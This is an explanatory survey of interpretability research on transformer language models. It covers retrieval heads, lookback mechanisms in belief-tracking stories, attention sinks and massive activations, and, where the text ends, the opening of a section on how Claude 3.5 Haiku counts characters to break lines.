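In models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families, only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, while 45–73% scored zero. Chat and long-context versions had almost the same retrieval heads as their base models (correlation above 0.8), so these heads seem to form during the original training.

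When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less harm. With only the strongest heads masked, models often gave part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. With more heads masked, they made up fluent but false answers. In unmasked runs where the model made up an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, which often receives a lot of attention whatever it is.

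Masking also made Mistral-7B-Instruct worse at answering questions about recent news articles, and at reasoning tasks when it wrote out its steps. It made little difference when the model answered the reasoning tasks directly, presumably because those answers came from knowledge stored in its weights.

These experiments show that the heads matter, but the copy score doesn't show how they find the needle or distinguish them from induction heads. Once the model has produced "eat", an induction head would attend to "sandwiches" because that word followed "eat" earlier, and this would count as copying from the needle. Only the first token of the answer clearly requires a mechanism other than induction.

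### Heads that respond to the question

A head could help to find a passage without ever attending to the exact word that the model produces next. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question to the relevant passages, before the model generates anything:

$$\text{query score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\ \sum_{j\in D^*} A^h_{ij}$$

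Here $q$ contains the tokens of the question and $D^*$ the tokens of the relevant passages. If a question has two tokens, and the head's total attention weight on the relevant passage is 0.3 from the first token and 0.5 from the second, the score is the average, 0.4. The method requires knowing which passages are relevant, but not what the correct answer is.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the 32 heads with the highest query scores were also among the 32 with the highest copy scores. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the copying heads did much less damage, even though Wu and colleagues' method had selected them using the same test.

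Zhang and colleagues also used the heads as a search tool, ranking passages by how much attention they received from the question. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages each method recovered on LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. Each method used 16 heads, except in the row for all heads.

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
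| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Highest copy scores on needle tests | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Highest query scores on needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Highest query scores on LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The new score improves results even with the old test data, especially in Qwen. Part of the gain in the last row comes from using related questions to choose the heads, although the researchers excluded those questions from the evaluation. Heads chosen using general questions from another dataset reached 83.9% and 80.2%.

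A model can find the right passage and still fail to use it. On a task that involved checking claims against whole books, Llama-3.2-3B ranked 94.6% of the relevant chapters among its top five, close to the 98.2% of Llama-3.1-70B. But when each model then judged the claims from those chapters, the small model was right 24.4% of the time and the large one 74.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the heads they identified are effective.

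### Different heads for different tokens

Both scores are averages over many examples, so they don't show that the active retrieval heads change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copy test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying from the needle at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads active in either of two consecutive steps were active in both.

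To test whether these changes matter, the researchers ran each step once to see which heads were copying, discarded the token, masked those heads and ran the step again. This hurt retrieval far more than masking a similar number of random heads or heads with high average scores. As they masked more of the active heads at each step, some of the 20 heads with the highest averages began to copy instead, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they were masking 20 active heads per step.

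Lin and colleagues conclude that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. But their comparison with a fixed group of heads is somewhat uneven, because they choose the active heads after seeing which token the model is about to produce, while the fixed group has to serve for every token. The comparison does show that a short list of top heads leaves out many that matter at particular steps.

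They also found that the model's final hidden state strongly predicts which heads will copy at the next step (a canonical correlation of 0.93), and describe this as a sign of internal planning. A simpler possible explanation is that copying a needle usually takes several tokens in a row, so a vector that reflects copying now would also predict copying at the next step.

In a more practical test, the researchers used five heads to select which parts of a text a model could see while it answered questions that required combining several facts. Choosing new heads at each step worked better than using five fixed ones in four of five models, though sometimes only slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.51 to 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads scored higher, 0.54 to 0.50.

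### Which dimensions the heads use

In a head with $d$ dimensions, rotary encoding rotates pair $i$ of the query and key dimensions (counting from zero) by $\theta^{-2i/d}$ radians per token, where the base $\theta$ is a constant that the model's designers choose. With $\theta = 500{,}000$ and $d = 128$, the fastest pair completes a full turn about every six tokens, and the slowest about every 2.6 million. Designers often raise $\theta$ so that a model can handle longer texts.

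Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether a larger RoPE base leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads and found no such pattern in four models. Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both with a base of 500,000, had 47 and 87, and Qwen2.5-7B, with a base of one million, had 59. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base.

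The stronger evidence comes from removing dimensions. Bayram hid a random five-character code in texts of 4,096 tokens, then set some dimensions to zero in 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads at once. Without any intervention, the model always found the code.

| Dimensions removed per head (of 128) | Accuracy: slowest removed | Accuracy: random ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
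| 64 | 0.07 | 0.375 |

Removing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered accuracy to 0.31 but also raised perplexity by 10%, so in that model these dimensions matter for more than retrieval.

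Over 4,096 tokens, the slow dimensions seem better suited to comparing content than to carrying long-range position, which is the role Bayram gives them. The 32 slowest dimensions in OLMo-2 turn by less than 13 degrees over that length, so they hardly distinguish a near token from a distant one. A match between query and key in these dimensions therefore adds almost the same amount to the score at any distance within that length, which helps a head find a fact wherever it appears.

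The list of heads depends heavily on the method used to find them. Bayram's main method checks whether a head attends most to the needle when the answer begins. A stricter method checks whether it attends to the right tokens while the model produces the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 14% of the heads selected by either method appeared in both lists, yet removing the slow dimensions destroyed nearly all retrieval with either list. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell by about 0.2 with the first list and by 1.0 with the second, so a weak result may only mean that the heads were poorly chosen.

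All these experiments used needle tests, and many of them ran only once.

### Making retrieval heads more effective

Retrieval heads can still pick out the right passage after the model's answers have become unreliable. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B by asking it to follow a path through a list of connections between points. Accuracy on individual steps fell from nearly perfect on short lists to about 20% at 32,000 tokens. Query-focused heads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% in most steps, but the total attention weight they gave it dropped sharply. Thousands of irrelevant tokens can together take most of the weight even when the relevant fact ranks near the top.

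Their method uses the ranking to correct the weights:

1. Before each new token, run the model up to its middle layers and average the attention of the query-focused heads.
2. Select the highest-ranked tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192.
3. Add $\log\beta$ to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, where $\beta$ is greater than 1, and run the full model.

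In the softmax, this multiplies the selected tokens' weights by $\beta$ before rescaling. If only one token is selected, its weight is 0.05, and $\beta$ is 2, its new weight is $0.10/1.05 \approx 0.095$. The method requires no training and improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-text benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms at 128,000 tokens.

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their normal responses over ones generated with their retrieval heads masked. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. The training conversations were short, averaging about 560 tokens for the prompt and response together.

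About a third of this gain didn't depend on masking retrieval heads, since the same training with other heads masked raised the score to 47.19. In Qwen3-8B, the method raised the score from 44.73 to 45.62, but masking random heads raised it slightly more, to 45.86. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, because other heads can't easily take over when those are masked. That would explain why Llama improved most, though they compared only four models.

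### Lookbacks: matching a pointer to an address

A needle test usually contains only one plausible answer, but many texts contain several, so a head needs some way to select the right one. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* examines this with short stories about two characters who each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The prompt asks what Bob believes the bottle contains and ends with "Answer:".

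The proposed mechanism, a lookback, uses two copies of the same label. One copy, the address, is stored beside the information, and the other, the pointer, is stored at the position that will need the information. A head's query depends on the pointer and its keys depend on the addresses, so the head attends to the position whose address matches the pointer. Its OV circuit then copies the content stored there, which the researchers call the payload, to the pointer's position. In an induction head, information about the first "A" moves only to the token after it, whereas in a lookback a copy also goes to the later position from which the head attends.

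The labels record order. "Bob" is the first character and "Carla" the second, whatever their names are, and the containers and drinks have similar labels. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the process works roughly like this:

1. In layers 20–34, the vectors at "Bob" and "bottle" contain the labels "first character" and "first object".
2. By layers 33–38, heads have copied both labels to "beer", where they form an address. The vector at "beer" also contains its own label, "first drink". The vector at "coffee" contains the three corresponding labels for second place.
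3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their labels move to those words and then, by about layer 34, to the colon at the end of the prompt. Together they form the pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "beer". The colon receives the payload, which is the label "first drink" and not yet the word itself.
5. This label serves as a new pointer. Between layers 52 and 56, it matches the same label at "beer", and heads copy the word "beer" to the colon.

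If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines "first character" with "second object". Neither drink has that address, and the correct answer is "unknown".

The first fetch is called the binding lookback because it depends on the link between a character, an object and a drink. The second is called the answer lookback. Lee and colleagues found related evidence in the smaller Llama 3.1-8B, where some heads choose the right box partly by an object's place in a list.

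### Swapping labels between stories

Attention patterns could show that the colon attends to "beer" in layers 52–56, but not whether the heads found the word through Bob's name, the bottle, or a label for first position. The researchers used a form of activation patching to tell these possibilities apart, because each explanation predicts a different answer under the patch.

Suppose the original story is the one above, but the question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla fills the cup with tea first, and Bob fills the bottle afterwards. The question is the same, and the answer is "tea". The researchers take the vector at the final colon in the second story and put it into the run on the original:

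- If the vector already contains the word, the model should answer "tea".
- If it refers to Carla's drink by her name, the answer should remain "coffee".
- If it contains the label "first drink", the model should answer "beer", because beer comes first in the original story.

For swaps in layers 34–52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. For swaps after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. These results are much more specific than those of a masking experiment, which usually shows only that the model does worse.

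A whole residual stream vector contains many kinds of information, so the researchers also swapped only a small part of it. They recorded vectors from 500 examples and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they varied. They then trained a mask to keep some of these directions and drop the rest. The training rewarded the answer that the theory predicted and penalised the number of directions kept. If the kept directions are the columns of $V$, the swap is

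$$h_{\text{new}} = VV^{\top}h_{\text{second}} + \left(I - VV^{\top}\right)h_{\text{original}}$$

In two dimensions, let the original vector be $(4,0)$, the second vector be $(1,7)$, and the only kept direction be the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The parts of the two vectors along the diagonal are $(2,2)$ and $(4,4)$. Replacing the original vector's part with the second's gives $(4,0)-(2,2)+(4,4)=(6,2)$. The original vector's part at right angles to the diagonal doesn't change.

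Subspace swaps changed the answers in the same layers as full swaps. Training searched for directions that would produce the predicted answer, so success on the training pairs alone would be weak evidence. The researchers used another 80 pairs for validation, and the full swaps didn't depend on the mask.

According to the theory, the binding lookback's pointers and addresses come from the same labels at the character and object words. Changing those labels should therefore change both copies, which would still match, so the answer should stay the same. Full swaps at those words did leave the answer mostly unchanged. But when the researchers held the vectors at the two drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, swaps in layers 20–34 made the model switch to the other drink.

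A third lookback seems to handle stories in which one character can watch the other. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, he should also know about the coffee. The researchers swapped vectors between a story with this visibility and one without it. Swapping the vectors for the visibility sentence alone changed the model's answer in layers 10–23, and swapping those for the question and answer tokens alone changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they swapped both, as expected if one part holds an address and the other a matching pointer. The evidence suggests that this lookback fetches the label of the character being watched, but this is less certain.

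### Which models can do the task

The researchers first tested 15 models on ten sets of 100 stories. Only three got more than 80% right both with and without statements about who can see whom. The table shows these three and some of the others.

| Model | Without visibility statements | With visibility statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
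| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

Full swaps gave similar results in the three best models, but the researchers ran subspace swaps only on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the experiments don't explain its mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still appeared to use the same mechanism in longer stories with three characters and three containers but no visibility statements. None of the three models could reliably solve the longer stories when they included visibility statements.

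The swaps identify the positions and layers involved more precisely than they identify the heads. To find the heads, the researchers compared each head's query and value matrices with the subspaces. The best matches for the answer lookback were in later layers. The researchers didn't remove those heads or calculate their copy scores. A head that fetches "beer" just before the model outputs it would count as copying in a needle test, but it isn't known whether the two methods identify the same heads.

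The subspaces may also be specific to one type of story. On BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories about beliefs, swaps at the final token of the prompt worked in nearly the same layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct as before. But the directions that held the label for the correct answer were substantially different, so researchers can't simply reuse a subspace found in one set of stories to read or change the model's answers in another.

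## Attention sinks and extreme activations at the first token

In most large language models, many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is, which makes that position an attention sink. Induction heads attend to the first token when they find no earlier match, and retrieval heads mostly attended to it when a model made up its answer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter model Qiu and colleagues tested in 2025, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer.

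The first token's vector in the residual stream also has a few coordinates that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. These are known as massive activations or spikes, and they appear in the same coordinates on every text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) identifies them in Llama-3-8B as coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062. Sinks and spikes usually occur together, but recent experiments have separated them, and researchers disagree about whether models need either.

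### From a spike to a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations form in several Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 in every head. An attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to the first token's vector in every text. In early layers, these maps turn the vector towards one particular direction. When Sun and colleagues placed each token of the vocabulary at the start of a text, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations, depending on the model. Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

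An early MLP layer then amplifies that direction. Recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two readings of the same input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\right)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Since both factors can grow with $x$, the output can grow with its square. For a coordinate $k$ that spikes, the result is roughly

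$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top}x)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large and the direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the spiking coordinates. They therefore spike together and in fixed proportions. Suppose $\lambda$ is 100 for one coordinate and −50 for another. A first token whose vector extends 3 units along $s$ gets 900 and −450, while an ordinary token that extends 0.1 units gets only 1 and −0.5.

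The spike persists because the values that later layers add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. In Llama 2 7B, it appears in the second layer and disappears in the 31st of 32, where the MLP adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

In between, every attention layer receives a normalized version of the vector. The table shows RMSNorm applied, without its learned scale, to the first tokens of two different texts and to an ordinary token. The last two coordinates stand for the rest of each vector.

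| Token | Stream vector | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| First token, text A | (900, −450, 2, −1) | (1.789, −0.894, 0.004, −0.002) |
| First token, text B | (400, −200, −3, 2) | (1.789, −0.894, −0.013, 0.009) |
| Ordinary token | (1, −0.5, 2, −1) | (0.8, −0.4, 1.6, −0.8) |

The ordinary token has the same last two coordinates as the first token of text A, and they remain prominent after normalization. In the first token of each text, the spike makes the divisor so large that the last two coordinates almost vanish, leaving nearly the same vector for both texts. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different spiking tokens had cosine similarities close to 1 after the early MLP layer.

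A head can use this constant vector as a fixed target. Suppose a head's key is the first normalized coordinate minus the third, and its query is 3 at every position. The first token's key is about 1.8 in both texts, and the ordinary token's key is −0.8. In a text with 100 such ordinary tokens, the first token gets an attention weight of 0.96 without the head using any information about the text.

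A head becomes a sink head only if its queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key is shorter than other keys but gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Its value vector is also short, as in the two-layer models.

### What triggers the spike

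Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute the spike to one layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7. The normalization before its MLP has unusually large learned scales in the coordinates where the first token's vector is concentrated, and the MLP amplifies the result far more than the MLPs in other layers do. Sinks appear in the next layer. When the researchers masked some of the strongly scaled coordinates in the input to attention, the sinks weakened and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B did slightly better on several benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 53.77 to 54.32.

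This mostly agrees with the account by Sun and colleagues, although they found two amplifying layers in Qwen2.5 7B. A larger correction concerns the squared formula above, which assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for spiking tokens. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama-2-7B.

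They found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the MLP random numbers, it produced massive activations if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

The output still grows with the square of this coordinate, but for a slightly different reason. When the coordinate is large, SiLU passes on the neurons whose gate weights for it are positive and switches off the others. In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 neurons then produces almost all of the output, and its output weights follow the same pattern as the spike. The other five models use two or three such neurons. It is still unknown why training selects a particular coordinate.

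### Removing the spike from trained models

If the chain is correct, removing the spike from a trained model should remove its sinks. Li tested this by clamping the three largest coordinates to zero or to a typical value after every layer.

| Model | Attention to first token, before | After clamping | Loss, before | After clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
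| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping removed the sink in Llama, and the freed attention spread thinly over the text. Heads attended to the current and previous tokens about as much as before, so clamping hadn't broken attention in general. In GPT-2 and Pythia the sink survived, but clamping badly damaged their predictions. Clamping random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model. GPT-2 and Pythia therefore depend on the original coordinates for something other than their sinks.

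The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't explain the difference. In an experiment on eight sequences, the largest jump in activations came two layers before the largest jump in first-token attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Li suggests that the type of normalization matters, since GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalization and Llama uses RMSNorm. This is a guess, because the experiment covered only three models, which also differ in size, position encoding and training data.

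Mao and colleagues intervened more narrowly, changing only coordinate 894 of the first token's vector just before the amplifying MLP in Llama-3.2-1B. Once the value was low enough, the massive activations disappeared and average attention to the first token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. This average includes early positions, which can attend to only a few tokens. In a ten-token sentence, evenly spread attention would give the first token an average of 0.29, so the remaining sink may be weaker than 0.46 suggests.

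### Training models without spikes

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens and with one change to the standard recipe. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
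| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Squashing function instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| A gate for each head, controlled by the current vector | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

These results show that models can have many attention sinks with small activation spikes, or enormous spikes with few sinks. A model without the usual normalization still used the first token as a fixed reference point, but through a different mechanism.

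This is consistent with the clamping result in Llama, because clamping shows what a finished model relies on, while training from scratch shows what a model could have learned instead. A trained Llama may well need its spikes to produce sinks, even if a slightly different architecture would have made the spikes unnecessary.

With 32 heads per layer, increasing the dimensions per head from 8 to 128 also raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra room for separating the first token's key from all the others.

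### Gated attention

A gate gives a head another way to contribute nothing. If $y_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ before the output matrix, the gated version is

$$\tilde y_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)\odot y_i$$

where $\sigma$ keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0.1 reduces the output to a tenth, wherever the head attends.

In the 15-billion-parameter model from 2025, gating lowered attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, report a similar result for models with the Pythia-410M architecture, where first-token attention fell from 0.084 to 0.013 and the massive activations from 320 to 67.4.

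Rizwan and colleagues got a different result in models with about one million parameters. Gating lowered the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but first-token attention fell only from 0.316 to 0.261. That drop could easily be chance, because first-token attention ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across three ungated models that differed only in their random seed. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model. Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, and it is weak evidence against the larger experiments.

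There is better evidence that a gate can shrink spikes without removing sinks. When all the heads in the 15-billion-parameter model shared one gate value, its largest activation fell to 286, but first-token attention was still 30.1%. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with a single gate value per token: the largest activation was 316 and the sink ratio was 31.2%. Gates that did not depend on the input left both spikes and sinks largely in place. It seems that a gate can replace a sink only if it switches individual heads on and off according to the current context.

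Attention residuals, which replace the stream's running sum with a weighted combination of earlier outputs, also lowered the largest activation in the small models from 97.9 to 38.9, but the sink did not shrink. Those models had failed to learn their task, so their attention patterns are hard to interpret.

### Gradients from many positions

During training, the influence may run from the sink to the spike. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient at a head's output at position $t$, the gradient for the first token's value vector is

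$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t A_{t1}\,\delta_t$$

A token that receives attention from hundreds of positions also receives gradients from all of them. In the ungated model that Kim and colleagues trained, this gradient was 25.4 times as large at the first token as at an average token. Gating reduced the ratio to 5.67. Massive activations could be a response to these large gradients, because normalization divides by the size of the vector, so a larger vector passes smaller gradients back to earlier layers.

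*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a direct test of this idea. When researchers weakened the gradients through the value vectors, massive activations stayed small but sinks persisted. Sinks may cause massive activations during training, and the trained model may then use those activations to maintain its sinks.

The link between attention sinks and extreme activations is even weaker in models that replace most attention layers with linear attention, a variant that uses less compute and keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. In these models, the sink tokens are less consistently the ones with the largest activations, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

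### The Ledger test

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether spikes are a by-product of the residual stream's double role. Layers read from and write to the stream as a workspace, and the unembedding also reads the answer from it. If this double role causes the spikes, separating the two roles should remove them.

Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, has two streams. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream, but they can only add to a second, protected stream. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only from the protected stream. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the outlier still appeared in the protected stream, in the same coordinate as in the scratch stream.

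At 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate in the protected stream was on average 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. But the largest coordinate was still 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average over all tokens, and a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.69. Vemula concludes that the outlier serves a purpose and that the model rebuilds it wherever it reads its answer.

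The experiment makes the double-role explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that the outlier is useful. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts as a plain copy, so the outlier may simply pass from one to the other. Layers still normalize their input in the usual way, so the experiment doesn't test Sun and colleagues' explanation. The corresponding figure in the standard model was 1.01, so its outlier wasn't concentrated on the first token. Vemula trained each design once and found no difference in how well the models predicted text.

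### What sinks and spikes might be for

The simplest explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one. A head must still attend to something when no token is relevant, and attending to a token with a small value vector adds the least to the residual stream. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. A head in Llama 2-7B is active on code but attends to the first token when the text is a Wikipedia article.

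Rizwan and colleagues found further support for this explanation by changing only what a small model had to predict. The model gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token when it had to predict every token, and 4.9% when it only had to answer the question at the end. It answered about equally well in both cases. The explanation also accounts for the effect of gates, but it doesn't explain why the first token's vector contains such large numbers.

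For some computations, a sink is provably necessary. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a task in which the model must output the average of all the tokens so far when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The start token has no content and doesn't count towards the average. For a single layer of softmax attention, the argument runs roughly as follows:

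1. Suppose the layer gives an ordinary token a substantial weight at a position where it should output zero.
2. To keep the output close to zero, the value and output matrices must map that token to almost nothing.
3. The layer then can't include the token's content in the average at the trigger, so it fails the task.
4. The only safe place for the weight is the start token. As the error approaches zero, the weight there must approach 1 at every position except the trigger.

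For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that solves the task without any sink by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The theorem makes the idea of unused attention precise, but it covers only models without MLP layers or gates and doesn't cover massive activations.

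Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, propose that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer adds information from other positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar. Attending to the first token slows this down. The first token suits this role because every later position can see it and it never takes in information from other tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

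Li estimated how much each head's attention pattern could temporarily amplify differences between positions if the model applied the pattern repeatedly. In 99.7% of Llama-3-8B's heads, the estimate was significantly lower than for a pattern with the same weights in shuffled order. Clamping the massive activations raised the estimate from 1.41 to 7.44. Sinks therefore limit the effect of attention, but this supports the over-mixing account only indirectly, because over-mixing erases differences rather than amplifying them, and the calculation leaves out the OV circuits and MLP layers.

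The training experiments fit that account less well. If over-mixing were the main reason for sinks, models trained to predict only tokens late in a long text should need them at least as much as others, but their sink ratio fell to 13.0%, and to 1.2% in one model trained only on positions 2,048 to 4,096. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words when the distant text isn't useful.

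They explain the spikes as a by-product of normalizing each layer's input but not its output. This design lets large values build up in the residual stream and turns them into a constant vector, which works like an extra parameter. Models with other kinds of normalization had much smaller spikes and predicted text equally well, which fits this explanation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites earlier findings that massive activations don't form if attention has explicit learned bias terms. The extra term in gpt-oss's softmax similarly lets a head ignore every token. Still, the losses after clamping show that a by-product of the architecture can become essential to a model trained with it.

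### How spikes distort measurements

Massive activations can dominate any calculation that sums over coordinates, such as cosine similarity. The two first-token vectors in the normalization example, (900, −450, 2, −1) and (400, −200, −3, 2), have a cosine similarity of more than 0.9999. Without the two spiking coordinates, the similarity falls to −0.99, which means the remaining parts of the vectors point in almost opposite directions.

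Researchers had already noticed that randomly chosen token vectors often have surprisingly high cosine similarities. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the similarity into one contribution per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, and finds that a handful of coordinates produce the high values. The vectors as a whole may vary much more than the average similarity suggests. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that for text encoders whose vectors crowd together in this way, measures that compare the ranks of coordinates or add up absolute differences can work better than cosine similarity.

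Variance is even more sensitive because it squares each value's difference from the mean. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and 0 at the other 99 tokens of a text. Its variance is 9,900. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a variance of 1, this coordinate accounts for 71% of the total variance. A search for the main directions of variation would find one dominant direction, even if the other 99 tokens differed in many ways. Estimates of how many dimensions a model's representations use can be wrong for the same reason.

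Sinks can have a similar effect even without large coordinates. If most positions attend to the first token, their head outputs share a component. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that attention outputs varied in more directions after the gate than before it. They put all coordinates on the same scale before measuring this, so a few large ones could not explain the difference.

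Rescaling every coordinate by its standard deviation, a common remedy, doesn't always solve the problem. In the variance example, the standard deviation is 99.5, so dividing by it would nearly erase any small differences among the other 99 tokens in that coordinate. Leaving out the first token before rescaling is usually safer, and so is checking full stops and line breaks for spikes.

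## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break a line

Much of the text that language models train on, including source code, email archives and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word wouldn't fit. A person can see how much room is left, but a language model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has.

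*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break a line. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve in the residual stream. Attention heads then compare this count with the line width by rotating one curve onto another. The case is now central to a dispute about whether features are straight directions, as most interpretability tools assume.

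### The task

In the main example, each line holds at most 50 characters. The last line has 42 so far, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop, but only eight are left, so the model breaks the line. It therefore has to estimate the current character count, the line width, the difference between them and the length of the next word.

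To test Claude 3.5 Haiku systematically, Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, using widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. The model adapted to every width and usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

### A curve in six dimensions

The simplest way to store a count would be along a single direction, with the vector extending further as the count rises. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 at first seemed to support this idea. It predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variation.

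But a linear probe can also fit a curve this well. If you space 150 points evenly along a half circle, the best linear probe for a point's number also has an $R^2$ of about 0.985, because one coordinate changes steadily from one end to the other.

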